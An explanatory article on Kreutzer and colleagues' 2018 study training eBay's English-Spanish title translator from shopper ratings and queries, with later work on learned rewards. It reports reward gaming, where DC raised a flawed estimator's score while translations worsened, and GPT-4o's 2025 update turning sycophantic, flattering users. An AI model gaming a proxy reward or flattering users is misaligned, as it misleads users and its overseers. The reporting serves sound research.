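# Julia Kreutzer and the eBay study of improving machine translation with user feedback

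## The eBay translation setting and how a system learns from feedback

Neural machine translation uses an artificial neural network that learns to translate from pairs of sentences, each an original and its human translation. These pairs are expensive because professional translators or skilled bilinguals have to produce them. A website that already runs a translation system might also be able to train it on feedback from its users, who may rate or click on the translations they read. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues trained a system on eBay shoppers' feedback on product titles translated from English into Spanish. The shoppers' five-star ratings were too unreliable to learn from directly, but their search queries gave a usable signal.

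Kreutzer and colleagues published the paper in June 2018 in the industry track of NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference. Julia Kreutzer, the first author, was a doctoral student at Heidelberg University under Stefan Riezler, the last author. Her university page, *Dr. Julia Kreutzer*, dates her research internship at eBay in Aachen to July–October 2017. In her thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020), she thanks the other two authors, Shahram Khadivi and Evgeny Matusov, among her internship supervisors. She writes that she ran the experiments, developed the training objectives and analysed the results, while eBay supplied the feedback, the product-title data, the baseline models and the expert annotations. The system ran on eBay's in-house software, and the thesis lists released code and data for her other studies but not for this one. She is now a senior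 research scientist at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, according to *Julia Kreutzer*, her profile at the Montreal AI institute Mila. On her website she describes the doctorate as "RLHF before it was cool", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies later used to train chatbots.

### From a Spanish query to a translated title

A shopper on eBay's Spanish site types a query in Spanish, for instance "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). eBay's software translates the query into English, a search engine finds matching products, and a second translation step turns their English titles into Spanish for the results page. On a product's page, the shopper could hover over the title to see the English original, along with five stars and a request to rate the translation. eBay had removed this rating feature by the time Kreutzer finished her thesis.

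Shoppers therefore left two kinds of feedback. The star ratings are explicit feedback, which users give when asked to judge a translation. The queries and clicks are implicit feedback, so researchers have to infer from them what users thought of the translation.

Product titles are hard for a system to translate because most are keywords that sellers string together without forming a sentence. One title in the data contains "Men Women Plastic Shoe Boxes". English readers can work out that the boxes are plastic and hold shoes, but Spanish usually joins such nouns with "de", so the translator has to decide which noun "plastic" describes. eBay's production system included "Mujer De Plástico" (plastic woman) in its translation, while the system that Kreutzer and colleagues started from produced "zapatos de plástico" (plastic shoes). The same starting system translated a set of makeup brushes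 as "galletas de maquillaje" (makeup biscuits).

### The baseline and its scores

That starting system, the baseline for the whole study, is an encoder-decoder network with attention, a standard design at the time. One part reads the English text, and another writes the Spanish one piece at a time, drawing on different parts of the English for each piece. Kreutzer and colleagues trained it on 2.7 million English-Spanish sentence pairs from public collections, including European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles. None of the pairs were product titles, but the researchers kept only the quarter of the available pairs that most resembled titles, so the data leaned somewhat towards eBay's subject matter. They used a development set of 1,619 translated titles to decide when to stop training.

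The researchers tested every system on a separate set of 1,000 titles with reference translations. The English titles are about ten words long, and the researchers counted 1,966 words in them that do not occur in the baseline's training data. The baseline can still try to translate these words because it works with fragments of words as well as whole ones.

Two automatic scores measure how close a translation comes to a reference. BLEU counts overlapping words and phrases:

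$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also appear in the reference, $p_2$ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four. The first factor lowers the score when the output, of length $c$, is shorter than the reference, of length $r$. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that were likely to match. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, and higher is better.

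TER, the translation error rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a group of words. A lower score is better. The baseline scores 28.38 BLEU and 57.58 TER, so its titles need roughly 58 edits for every 100 words of reference.

Both scores measure agreement with particular wordings, which is not quite the same as correctness. For one test title for a drill, one reference translation has "taladro" and the other has "perforación". A difference of a few tenths of a point on either scale is weak evidence that a shopper would understand the title better.

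### One judgment for one translation

In ordinary training, the network has a reference for each source text, which is an example of a good translation. A shopper's rating provides much less information. It applies only to the translation on the screen, and a two-star rating doesn't identify which word was wrong or what should have replaced it. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever finds out what that lever pays and nothing about the others. In translation, the levers are all the Spanish strings the system could have produced, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

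The most direct way to learn from such feedback is online learning, in which the system translates, the user responds, and the system adjusts its parameters before the next translation. To find better translations than the one it currently rates highest, the system must sometimes show others, which is called exploration. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a live shopping site it means showing customers translations that may well be worse than the best available, and Kreutzer notes that the company could lose customers as a result. Online learning also changes the live system continually, so the company cannot test a new version before customers see it.

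Companies usually prefer offline learning. The deployed system keeps running and stores each source text, its translation and the feedback in a log. Engineers train another system on the log, test it, and deploy it only once it does better than the one in use.

Learning from logged feedback is difficult because the feedback concerns the translations of the older system, called the logging system, and the new system would often have translated differently. Training on the log therefore involves the counterfactual question of what feedback the new system would have received in the old one's place. This question is harder to answer the more the two systems differ, and here they were quite different. Shoppers had rated translations from eBay's production system, while the system being trained was a baseline that had never trained on product titles. Logging in commercial systems is also normally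 deterministic, which means that users see only the system's top choice, so the log contains no feedback on the alternatives. Kreutzer and colleagues took two training methods made for such logs in an older type of translation system, deterministic propensity matching (DPM) and doubly controlled estimation (DC), and adapted them to neural networks.

Earlier work on bandit learning for translation simulated its users. In the usual experiment, a program compares the system's translation with a reference hidden from the learner, then gives the learner the resulting score as if it came from a person. Some researchers tried to make these ratings more realistic. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested their algorithm on ratings with the skew, variance and coarse steps of human ones. Simulated ratings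 were still based on translation quality, whereas a shopper may be rating the photograph, the product or the last delivery. The eBay study was the first to train a neural translation system on logged feedback from real users.

### Three sources of reward

Each method in the study needs a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good a translation is. Kreutzer and colleagues write it as $\Delta(y)$ for a translation $y$ and obtain it in three ways.

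The simplest reward is the shopper's own star rating, rescaled. It is the only reward that comes directly from a person, and it exists only for translations that somebody rated. Nobody can ask the same shopper, in the same circumstances, how they would have rated the new system's translation.

A scoring function avoids this problem by computing a reward for any translation. It can compare the translation with either a logged translation that did well with users or the shopper's query. The logged translation serves as a pseudo-reference, which is a machine translation used as if it were a correct human one. This comparison uses sentence-level BLEU, a version of the score adjusted so that a sentence without any matching four-word sequence does not drop to zero. The query can be used because a title that contains the words the shopper typed is probably useful.

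The remaining option is a reward estimator, a separate model that learns from the log to predict the reward of translations nobody has rated. It too can score any translation, but its predictions may be wrong, and a translation system that trains on them will learn to produce titles the estimator scores highly, whether or not the titles improve.

### Imitation, sampling and the mixture of both

The standard way to train a translation network is maximum likelihood estimation. The network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible translation $y$ of a source text $x$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the given translations as probable as possible:

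$$L^{\text{MLE}}(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_\theta\left(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}\right)$$

The formula has no reward term. To bring in user feedback, Kreutzer and colleagues filter the log for translations that users seem to have liked and use them in place of $y^{(s)}$ as pseudo-references. They call this a bandit-to-supervised conversion. It is easy to do, but the new system will copy any of the logging system's mistakes that pass the filter, along with its successes. The method also makes the cause of any improvement unclear. The users' choices might have helped, or the baseline might have improved just from training on thousands of translated titles for the first time.

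Minimum risk training puts the reward inside the formula. For each source text the system draws a small set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ of its own translations, five in this study. Their probabilities are tiny fractions of the total, so the method rescales them to add up to one within the set:

$$q_\theta^{\alpha}(\tilde{y} \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

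It then weights each sampled translation's reward by its rescaled probability and adds up the results:

$$R^{\text{MRT}}(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \; \sum_{\tilde{y} \in \mathcal{S}(x^{(s)})} q_\theta^{\alpha}\left(\tilde{y} \mid x^{(s)}\right)\,\Delta(\tilde{y})$$

Training raises this sum, the average reward the system can expect from its own samples. ("Risk" is the expected loss, and lowering the loss amounts to raising the reward.)

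Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system samples three translations with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and that their rewards are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the rescaled probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the expected reward is 0.425. The second and third translations have rewards above that average, so training makes them more probable and makes the first, initially the most probable, less so. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the system's existing probabilities affect the rescaled ones. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the rescaled probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

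The method needs a reward for every sample, including translations that no shopper ever saw. Star ratings cannot supply this by themselves, so minimum risk training has to rely on a scoring function or an estimator. It also starts badly from nothing, because a system that samples only poor translations finds little reward to climb towards. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore began from the trained baseline and combined the two objectives into one, which they call MIX:

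$$R^{\text{MIX}}(\theta) = \lambda \cdot R^{\text{MLE}}(\theta) + R^{\text{MRT}}(\theta)$$

The first term, the maximum likelihood objective from above, trains the system to reproduce the pseudo-references, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term has the system generate its own translations and favours those with higher rewards. In the basic version, the reward is sentence-level BLEU against the same pseudo-reference, so both terms train the system towards the logged translation, and users' opinions only affect which logged translations are kept. A variant called W-MIX gives a reward to each word that matches the shopper's query.

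How much each term contributed to MIX is uncertain, because the paper's main text gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, while its appendix and the appendix to Kreutzer's thesis give $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. The discrepancy may matter less than a factor of ten suggests. When $\alpha$ is this small, the reward term's effect on the network is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, so both pairs of values keep imitation and reward in about the same balance.

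## Learning from old logs, tested with simulated ratings

DPM and DC both have to cope with the fact that the older system chose which translations went into the log.

### Why a log without exploration is hard to learn from

The usual correction for the older system's choices is inverse propensity scoring. The propensity $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the probability with which the logging system showed translation $y$ for source text $x$. From $n$ logged translations, the method estimates the average reward of a new system as

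$$\hat{V}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta(y_t)\,\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

If the old system showed a translation one time in ten and the new system would show it half the time, the log contains a fifth as many examples of it as the new system would have produced. The method therefore counts each of their rewards five times. Over many examples, these weights correct for how often the old system showed each translation, provided that it had some chance of showing every translation the new one might show.

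With deterministic logging, the propensity is 1 for the system's top choice and 0 for every other translation. Dividing by the propensity therefore has no effect, and reweighting can't make up for translations that never appear in the log.

Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, proved that a larger log may not help in judging a new system. Their main application was advertising. In those terms, the proof has an old system that always puts ad 1 on page A, where nobody clicks it, and ad 2 on page B, where everybody does. A new system would swap the ads. The log would look the same whether the swapped ads got a click every time or never. This is true even though the old system shows each ad half the time, so showing every option often is not enough if the system's choice depends on the page.

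*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) showed that a deterministic log can be enough if the logging system changed over time. Researchers often cite this paper too for the pessimistic conclusion that deterministic logs are not enough, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence do in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020). A system that always showed one ad on the first day and another on the second has in effect tried both, and the learner can treat the choice as random. The method still undervalues options that the old system rarely chose. It is also little help in translation, where companies seldom change the deployed system and a few versions could cover only a tiny part of the possible outputs.

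### DPM and the problem of rewarding everything

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) nevertheless trained translation systems on deterministic logs in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. They suggested that such logs contain some exploration by accident, because the same word recurs in many sentences and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it. To take an invented example, a system might translate "case" as "funda" (sleeve) in one phone title and as "caja" (box) in another. If the titles with "funda" earn higher rewards, the new system can learn to use it where the old one wrote "caja". This explanation is a conjecture, and how much a log varies in this way depends on the texts.

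Their starting point was inverse propensity scoring with every propensity set to 1, which leaves the average of each logged reward times the new system's probability for that translation:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta(y^{(h)})\, p_\theta(y^{(h)} \mid x^{(h)})$$

Here $H$ is the number of logged translations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so raising the probability of any logged translation with a reward above 0 raises the total. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that the formula is largest when the system gives probability 1 to every such translation, including the bad ones.

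The remedy is to replace each probability with its share of the total. In the version that Kreutzer and colleagues used for neural networks, the total runs over the current batch of $B$ logged translations:

$$R^{\text{DPM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta(y^{(h)})\, \bar{p}_\theta(y^{(h)} \mid x^{(h)}), \qquad \bar{p}_\theta(y^{(h)} \mid x^{(h)}) = \frac{p_\theta(y^{(h)} \mid x^{(h)})}{\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_\theta(y^{(b)} \mid x^{(b)})}$$

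Suppose an invented batch contains translations of two different titles. The first translation has probability 0.02 and reward 1, and the second has probability 0.08 and reward 0.2. The formula without shares gives (0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.018. If training doubles the second probability to 0.16, the value rises to 0.026, so making a poor translation more likely increases the value. With shares, the two translations start at 0.2 and 0.8 of the total, which gives (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.18. Doubling the second probability changes the shares to about 0.11 and 0.89, and the value falls to about 0.144 because the poor translation's larger share reduces the good one's.

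Shares cause a different problem, because the system can maximise the formula by keeping one translation with the top reward and reducing the probability of all the other logged translations to zero. In the example, the value is highest, at 0.5, when the second translation's probability is zero, and this would be true even if that translation's reward were 0.9. The probability taken from a translation has to go to other translations of the same title, and the formula doesn't prevent those from being worse.

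The neural version also depends on small batches. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler calculated shares over 10,000 or 30,000 logged translations at a time and warned that shares from small batches could be unreliable. Kreutzer and colleagues used batches of 30, because using the whole log would mean rescoring it with the neural network after every update. The 2020 overview by Kreutzer and colleagues describes a later workaround, which calculates the total over the whole log using parameters from an earlier step. This method had worked with real human feedback for semantic parsing, the task of turning a question into a formal query.

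### DC and its reward estimator

Doubly controlled estimation adds a reward estimator, written $\hat{\Delta}_\phi$:

$$R^{\text{DC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\left(\Delta(y^{(h)}) - \hat{\Delta}_\phi(y^{(h)})\right)\bar{p}_\theta(y^{(h)} \mid x^{(h)}) + \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}(x^{(h)})} \hat{\Delta}_\phi(y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x^{(h)})\right]$$

The first term is DPM with the estimator's prediction subtracted from the logged reward, which leaves only the estimator's error. In the second term, the system samples five new translations of the same title, and the estimator scores each one. If the estimator were perfect, the first term would be zero and the system would learn entirely from its own samples. The second term lets the system explore new translations without showing them to customers, and it directs the probability freed by DPM towards translations with high estimated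 rewards.

In practice, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of past rewards, known as a reward baseline (unrelated to the baseline translation system), from each reward. Without it, training still gives some encouragement to a poor translation with a reward of 0.3. If the average so far is 0.5, the reward becomes −0.2, and training makes the translation less likely. In DC, they subtracted the average logged reward in the first term, in place of the estimator's prediction, and the average estimated reward in the second. The effect should be greatest in the second term, because in the first, the DPM part, the shares in a batch add up to one, so subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which translations training favours.

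Both methods worked on the older type of translation system with simulated rewards. For German-English talks, Lawrence and colleagues improved a score of 22.76 BLEU by 0.67 with DPM and by 1.41 with DC. A refined DC that also adjusts the estimator's weight gained 2.02, while tuning on human references gained 2.82. Logs in which the old system had chosen its translations at random gave similar results, so deterministic logging did little harm in these tests. But the systems were linear models with only 12 to 14 features to weight, while a neural network has millions of parameters that training can change for the worse.

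### The simulation on product titles

To test the neural versions, Kreutzer and colleagues used 62,162 product titles and descriptions for which eBay had human translations. The baseline system translated each text, and the translation's sentence-level BLEU score against the human version replaced a shopper's rating. For comparison, they also used an online learner, which received a score for each translation it sampled during training, and two systems trained on the human translations themselves. The results for those two systems come from Kreutzer's thesis.

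| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no feedback | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM, rewards shuffled | 28.20 | 57.89 |
| DPM | 30.19 | 56.28 |
| DC | 31.11 | 55.05 |
| Online learning | 31.78 | 51.11 |
| Imitating human translations | 31.72 | 53.02 |
| MIX with human translations | 34.79 | 48.56 |

The shuffled run, the most informative control, used the same texts and translations as DPM but assigned the rewards at random. It did slightly worse than the baseline, so DPM's gain of 1.81 BLEU came from the rewards rather than from exposure to product titles alone.

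DC achieved about four-fifths of the online learner's gain in BLEU without needing ratings for any new translations. Its estimator predicted the true scores well, with a correlation of 0.88 on texts held out from its training. Measured by TER, DC achieved only about two-fifths of the online gain. BLEU somewhat overstates the improvement of all these learners, because their reward was a version of BLEU.

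Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment on French-English news, using the same data as the earlier work on linear systems. The neural baseline, trained on European Parliament proceedings, scored 27.55 BLEU. DPM left the score almost unchanged at 27.54, although it had improved the linear system by nearly a point. DC reached 28.20 and online learning 28.02, while training on human translations reached 32.48. DC's gain was only about an eighth of the gain from human translations, so its success on product titles may not carry over to other kinds of text.

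Part of the reason may be beam search, which keeps several partial translations before the system chooses one. This limited exploration may already find some of the translations that learning would make more probable. When the system instead took the most probable next piece at each step, the gains were larger, at 1.07 for DC and 1.61 for online learning, but DPM still gained almost nothing.

### Differences between the simulation and the real ratings

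Neither method improved the system when Kreutzer and colleagues trained it on shoppers' star ratings. In her thesis, Kreutzer concludes that learning from explicit feedback succeeds only in a simulation without noise. The simulated ratings had no noise because the same translation always received the same score, which always measured agreement with a reference.

The two experiments also differed in where the logged translations came from. In the simulation, the baseline had produced them itself, so training began with translations to which the network already gave high probability. The shoppers had rated translations from eBay's production system, which could be quite improbable under the baseline. DPM weights rewards by the network's own probabilities, so this mismatch could weaken or distort what it learns even from perfect ratings. The learning rate for DC also differed, at 0.002 in the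 simulation and 0.000002 on the real ratings. A simulation that scored the production system's translations against references would have helped to separate the effect of noisy ratings from that of the mismatch, but the published experiments don't include one.

### Highlighting the correct words

Later in 2018, Pavel Petrushkov and two of the eBay co-authors, his colleagues Khadivi and Matusov, simulated a different kind of feedback in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*. They supposed that users would highlight the correct part of a translation. In the simulation, a program highlighted the longest run of words that the translation shared with a human reference. The system then trained on its own translations but learned to reproduce only the highlighted words.

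On English-Spanish e-commerce text, the baseline system scored 32.7 BLEU. Training on its own translations without any feedback raised the score to 35.6, which shows how much a system can gain just from training on the right kind of text. The best feedback on whole sentences raised the score only to 36.2, while highlighting raised it to 38.8. On German-English news, highlighting had a smaller advantage over sentence-level feedback, scoring 32.3 compared with 31.6. Highlighting probably helps because it separates the good words in a flawed translation from the bad ones.

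Unlike the eBay simulation, this one included tests in which the simulated users made mistakes. When they failed to highlight a quarter of the correct words, the English-Spanish score barely changed. Wrong highlights lowered the score more. It was 38.1 when 10% of the highlighted words were wrong, and it fell to 35.6, the same as with no feedback, when half were wrong. Real users' mistakes might be less random, and the researchers knew of no data set of real highlights to test on.

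### Learned quality models in place of users

Developers in 2025 and 2026 often tune translation systems against a learned quality model, which predicts how people would judge a translation. It does the same job as DC's reward estimator, but it is trained on human judgments collected to evaluate many translation systems. Because it can score any translation the system samples, developers don't need a log of past outputs and largely avoid the problem of missing exploration. The result depends instead on how well the quality model predicts human judgment.

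In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2025), Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues used a quality model called CometKiwi to tune a system that translates English into 30 languages. For each of 8,000 source texts, the system sampled 64 translations and added its top choice. CometKiwi scored them all, and training made the best one more probable relative to a randomly chosen worse one. The researchers repeated this for five rounds with new samples, using only five of the 30 languages.

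Average BLEU on one test set rose from 34.19 to 35.31. A system tuned this way might learn to exploit CometKiwi's errors, so Uhlig and colleagues also checked two other learned measures, which improved in all 30 languages. Professional translators then marked errors in 100 texts each in Japanese and Lithuanian, neither of which was among the five. The weighted error score fell from 6.26 to 5.22 points per text in Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian. The translators' evaluation is better evidence than BLEU alone, although it covers only two languages and one quality model.

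More recent systems combine several rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes Google models trained on a set that includes MetricX, a learned model that predicts an error score from 0 to 25. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, gives half the weight to MetricX and half to ChrF++, a measure of word and character overlap with a reference. MetricX is also the main reward in *CAT-Translate* (2026), a family of small Japanese-English models, whose developers found that it penalizes translations with an added explanation rather lightly. Training on MetricX alone would therefore do little to discourage such explanations.

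## What users' star ratings taught the system

Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site left about 148,000 star ratings on 69,412 translated titles. Kreutzer and colleagues used each title's average rating as the reward for its translation. About two-thirds of the titles had only one rating, and the rest had just over four on average. Most ratings were very high, and 40,064 titles (58%) averaged five stars. Because these titles all had the same reward, the system could not learn from the ratings which of their translations were better.

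eBay did not explain the scale to shoppers, so a strict shopper's three stars could express the same opinion as a generous shopper's five. Researchers can usually correct for this by comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings. As Kreutzer explains in her thesis, this was impossible here because the researchers had only the combined ratings for each title.

### How experts judged the ratings

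To check the shoppers' ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual annotators, whom they call experts, give their own star ratings to 1,000 of the translations. Unlike the shoppers, the experts had written instructions. A translation needed all the information in the English title to get four stars and also had to be fluent to get five.

The experts seldom agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

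$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two experts gave the same rating, and $P_e$ is how often they would have done so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.12. For example, if chance alone would have produced matching ratings 25% of the time, a kappa of 0.12 would mean that theirs matched 34% of the time. The experts' average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the shoppers' (rank correlation −0.05).

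Three other annotators judged whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shoppers' ratings. At least two of the three agreed with the shopper in only 42.3% of cases. The annotators were more consistent with one another, with a kappa of 0.45, and tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

One listing for bean seeds, "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP", was translated as "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66, and the second group of annotators called the shoppers' rating incorrect. But the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one. A shopper who reads no English might not realise that the listing is for beans. The experts' instructions allow three stars at most for a translation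 with such errors, so the shoppers' rating may have been more accurate.

The experts' ratings are therefore a weak standard for judging the shoppers' ratings. Disagreement among the experts would partly hide any real relationship between the two sets of ratings, although a strong one would probably still have been visible across 1,000 titles. Kappa may also make the experts look less consistent than they were, because it treats the difference between four and five stars as just as large as the difference between one and five.

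The 42.3% figure probably understates how often experts would agree with the ratings as a whole. The researchers chose a balanced sample, presumably with similar numbers of ratings at each level, so it contained a far larger share of low ratings than the full log. If the annotators accepted 80% of five-star ratings and 33% of all others, for example, they would agree with about 42% of a balanced sample but about 60% of the log. Higher agreement across the log would be little help to a learner, however, because the annotators trusted the low ratings least, and those ratings could have taught the system what to avoid.

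### Training directly on the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the ratings more directly by checking whether a translation system could learn from them. They tried DPM, which weights logged translations by their rewards, and DC, which also uses an estimator to score new translations. They then trained systems to reproduce the logged translations, ignoring the size of the rewards.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
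|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no feedback | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM, ratings shuffled | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| DC | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| MIX, all logged translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| MIX, five-star translations only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| MIX, random subset of equal size | 34.16 | 48.12 |

DPM did slightly worse than the baseline, and its BLEU score did not change when the researchers shuffled the ratings among the titles. They concluded that learning from the star ratings was equivalent to learning from noise. DPM had worked at the same learning rate in the simulation, so the rate was not the problem.

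The shuffled run is a weaker control here than in the simulation, because so many titles had five stars that about a third of all titles would have kept five stars after shuffling. The mismatch between the production system and the baseline may also have contributed.

DC's average BLEU score was almost the same as the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across runs, but its TER rose from 57.58 to 64.25.

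### Why the reward estimator failed

DC's estimator was a small neural network that read a title and its translation and predicted the shoppers' average rating. On titles held out from training, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings, compared with 0.88 in the simulation. Its typical error was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The estimator predicted real ratings poorly, partly because of how they were distributed. It was trained to minimise squared error, which encourages predictions close to the average. This worked for the simulated scores, most of which were near the middle of their range, but the real ratings were mostly five stars, with some much lower ones. The researchers gave rare ratings extra weight in training, but the predictions remained poor.

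DC raised the estimated reward it was trained to raise. With the estimator's scores multiplied by 100, the baseline's translations scored 53.93, DC's scored 1.49 points higher, and DPM's scored only 0.04 points higher. To interpret these gains, Kreutzer damaged the baseline's translations in several ways and had the estimator score them again. Shuffling the words reduced BLEU from 28.38 to 4.87 but lowered the estimated reward by only 0.6 points. Replacing each translation with the original English raised the reward slightly. Even an empty translation scored 28.89, more than half the baseline's score.

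A gain of 1.49 from this estimator therefore doesn't show that the translations improved. Kreutzer suggests that the high ratings made its estimates too optimistic and that the lack of exploration in the log may have contributed. The production system presumably never showed shoppers scrambled or empty titles, so the estimator had no low-rated examples of these to learn from. Kreutzer also says it might have been better to train the estimator to rank translations. She reports the damage test only for the estimator trained on stars, so it's unclear how much of the weakness came from the ratings rather than the design.

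No shoppers rated the new systems' translations, so the experiments can't rule out that DC's titles would have received more stars, though its much worse TER makes this unlikely.

### The gain from seeing product titles

MIX did far better. It trains the system to reproduce logged translations and also rewards the system's own translations for resembling them. Trained on only the five-star translations, the system scored 34.35 BLEU, about six points above the baseline. On its own, this result suggests that user feedback helped.

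The most important control was a same-sized random selection of logged translations, regardless of their ratings. It scored 34.16, and the full log, including every badly rated title, scored 34.47. The differences between the three MIX systems were not statistically significant, so the gain came mostly from training on product titles, and the stars added little or nothing.

The random subset still contained 55% five-star translations, so it was not very different from the filtered set. The published experiments don't include a system trained only on badly rated translations, which would have been a sharper test.

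eBay's production system also gave MIX good translations to learn from. Training on human translations of a similar number of texts had raised MIX's BLEU score to 34.79, and training on the production system's output gave about 95% of that improvement. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to back-translation, a common technique in which one translation system produces training examples for another. In her thesis, Kreutzer recommends copying an existing system's output in this way as a baseline for all later work on learning from feedback such as star ratings.

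### Ratings from recruited raters

The eBay results left open whether more careful ratings would have helped. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler investigated this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from one to five, while 14 others saw two translations of the same sentence and chose the better one or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice so the researchers could check whether each person answered consistently.

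Knowing who had given each rating also let them correct for strict and generous raters. If rater $j$ gives translation $i$ the rating $r_{ij}$, the corrected rating is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar{r}_j}{s_j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is that rater's average and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of their ratings. If one rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3 stars and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the corrected ratings are identical.

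The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts close ratings as partial agreement. Agreement on the five-point scale was 0.23 before the correction and 0.28 after it. Agreement on the pairwise choices was 0.24, even though many researchers assume that comparing two translations is easier than rating one. The students found comparisons slightly easier but struggled when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

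Removing raters who often contradicted themselves had a larger effect. Agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight most consistent raters who used the five-point scale, and to 0.39 among the five most consistent raters who compared pairs of translations. None of these corrections could be made to the eBay data.

The researchers then trained reward estimators on the judgments. For the pairwise choices, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the estimated rewards $\hat{r}$ of two translations into the probability that people prefer one of them:

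$$\hat{P}(y^1 \succ y^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(y^1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(y^1)} + e^{\hat{r}(y^2)}}$$

Two translations with equal rewards each have a 50% chance, and the chance moves towards 0 or 1 as the rewards grow apart.

A translation system trained on news and other general text scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Training it directly on the 800 ratings with DPM raised the score to 27.5. Using an estimator trained on the pairwise choices raised it to 27.8, and using one trained on the five-point ratings raised it to 28.1. An estimator trained on simulated ratings of the same translations reached 28.2, so the students' ratings were almost as useful as noise-free ones. Human translations of the talks would have given a much larger gain, up to seven points.

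Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler's results only partly support their conclusion that learning depends on reliable feedback. Using just the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled agreement, but the score stayed at 28.1, perhaps because there were fewer ratings to learn from. The estimators also needed more data than the students could provide, so about 80% of their training batches came from 90,000 other translations with simulated ratings. The main results include no estimator trained on the simulated ratings alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the students' ratings.

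The study differed from eBay's in more than reliability. The students judged complete sentences, and half of the translations came from the system that the researchers later improved.

In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues argue that the interface used to collect feedback influences the reward a system learns from, and therefore how well it ultimately performs. They call for research on interfaces as well as algorithms. As evidence that five-point ratings are more reliable than pairwise choices, they cite agreement scores of 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the pairwise choices. That advantage appeared only after the researchers removed half of the five-point raters and nearly two-thirds of the pairwise raters.

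### Thumbs and hearts in chatbots

AI companies have since trained chatbots on quick ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or rash decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

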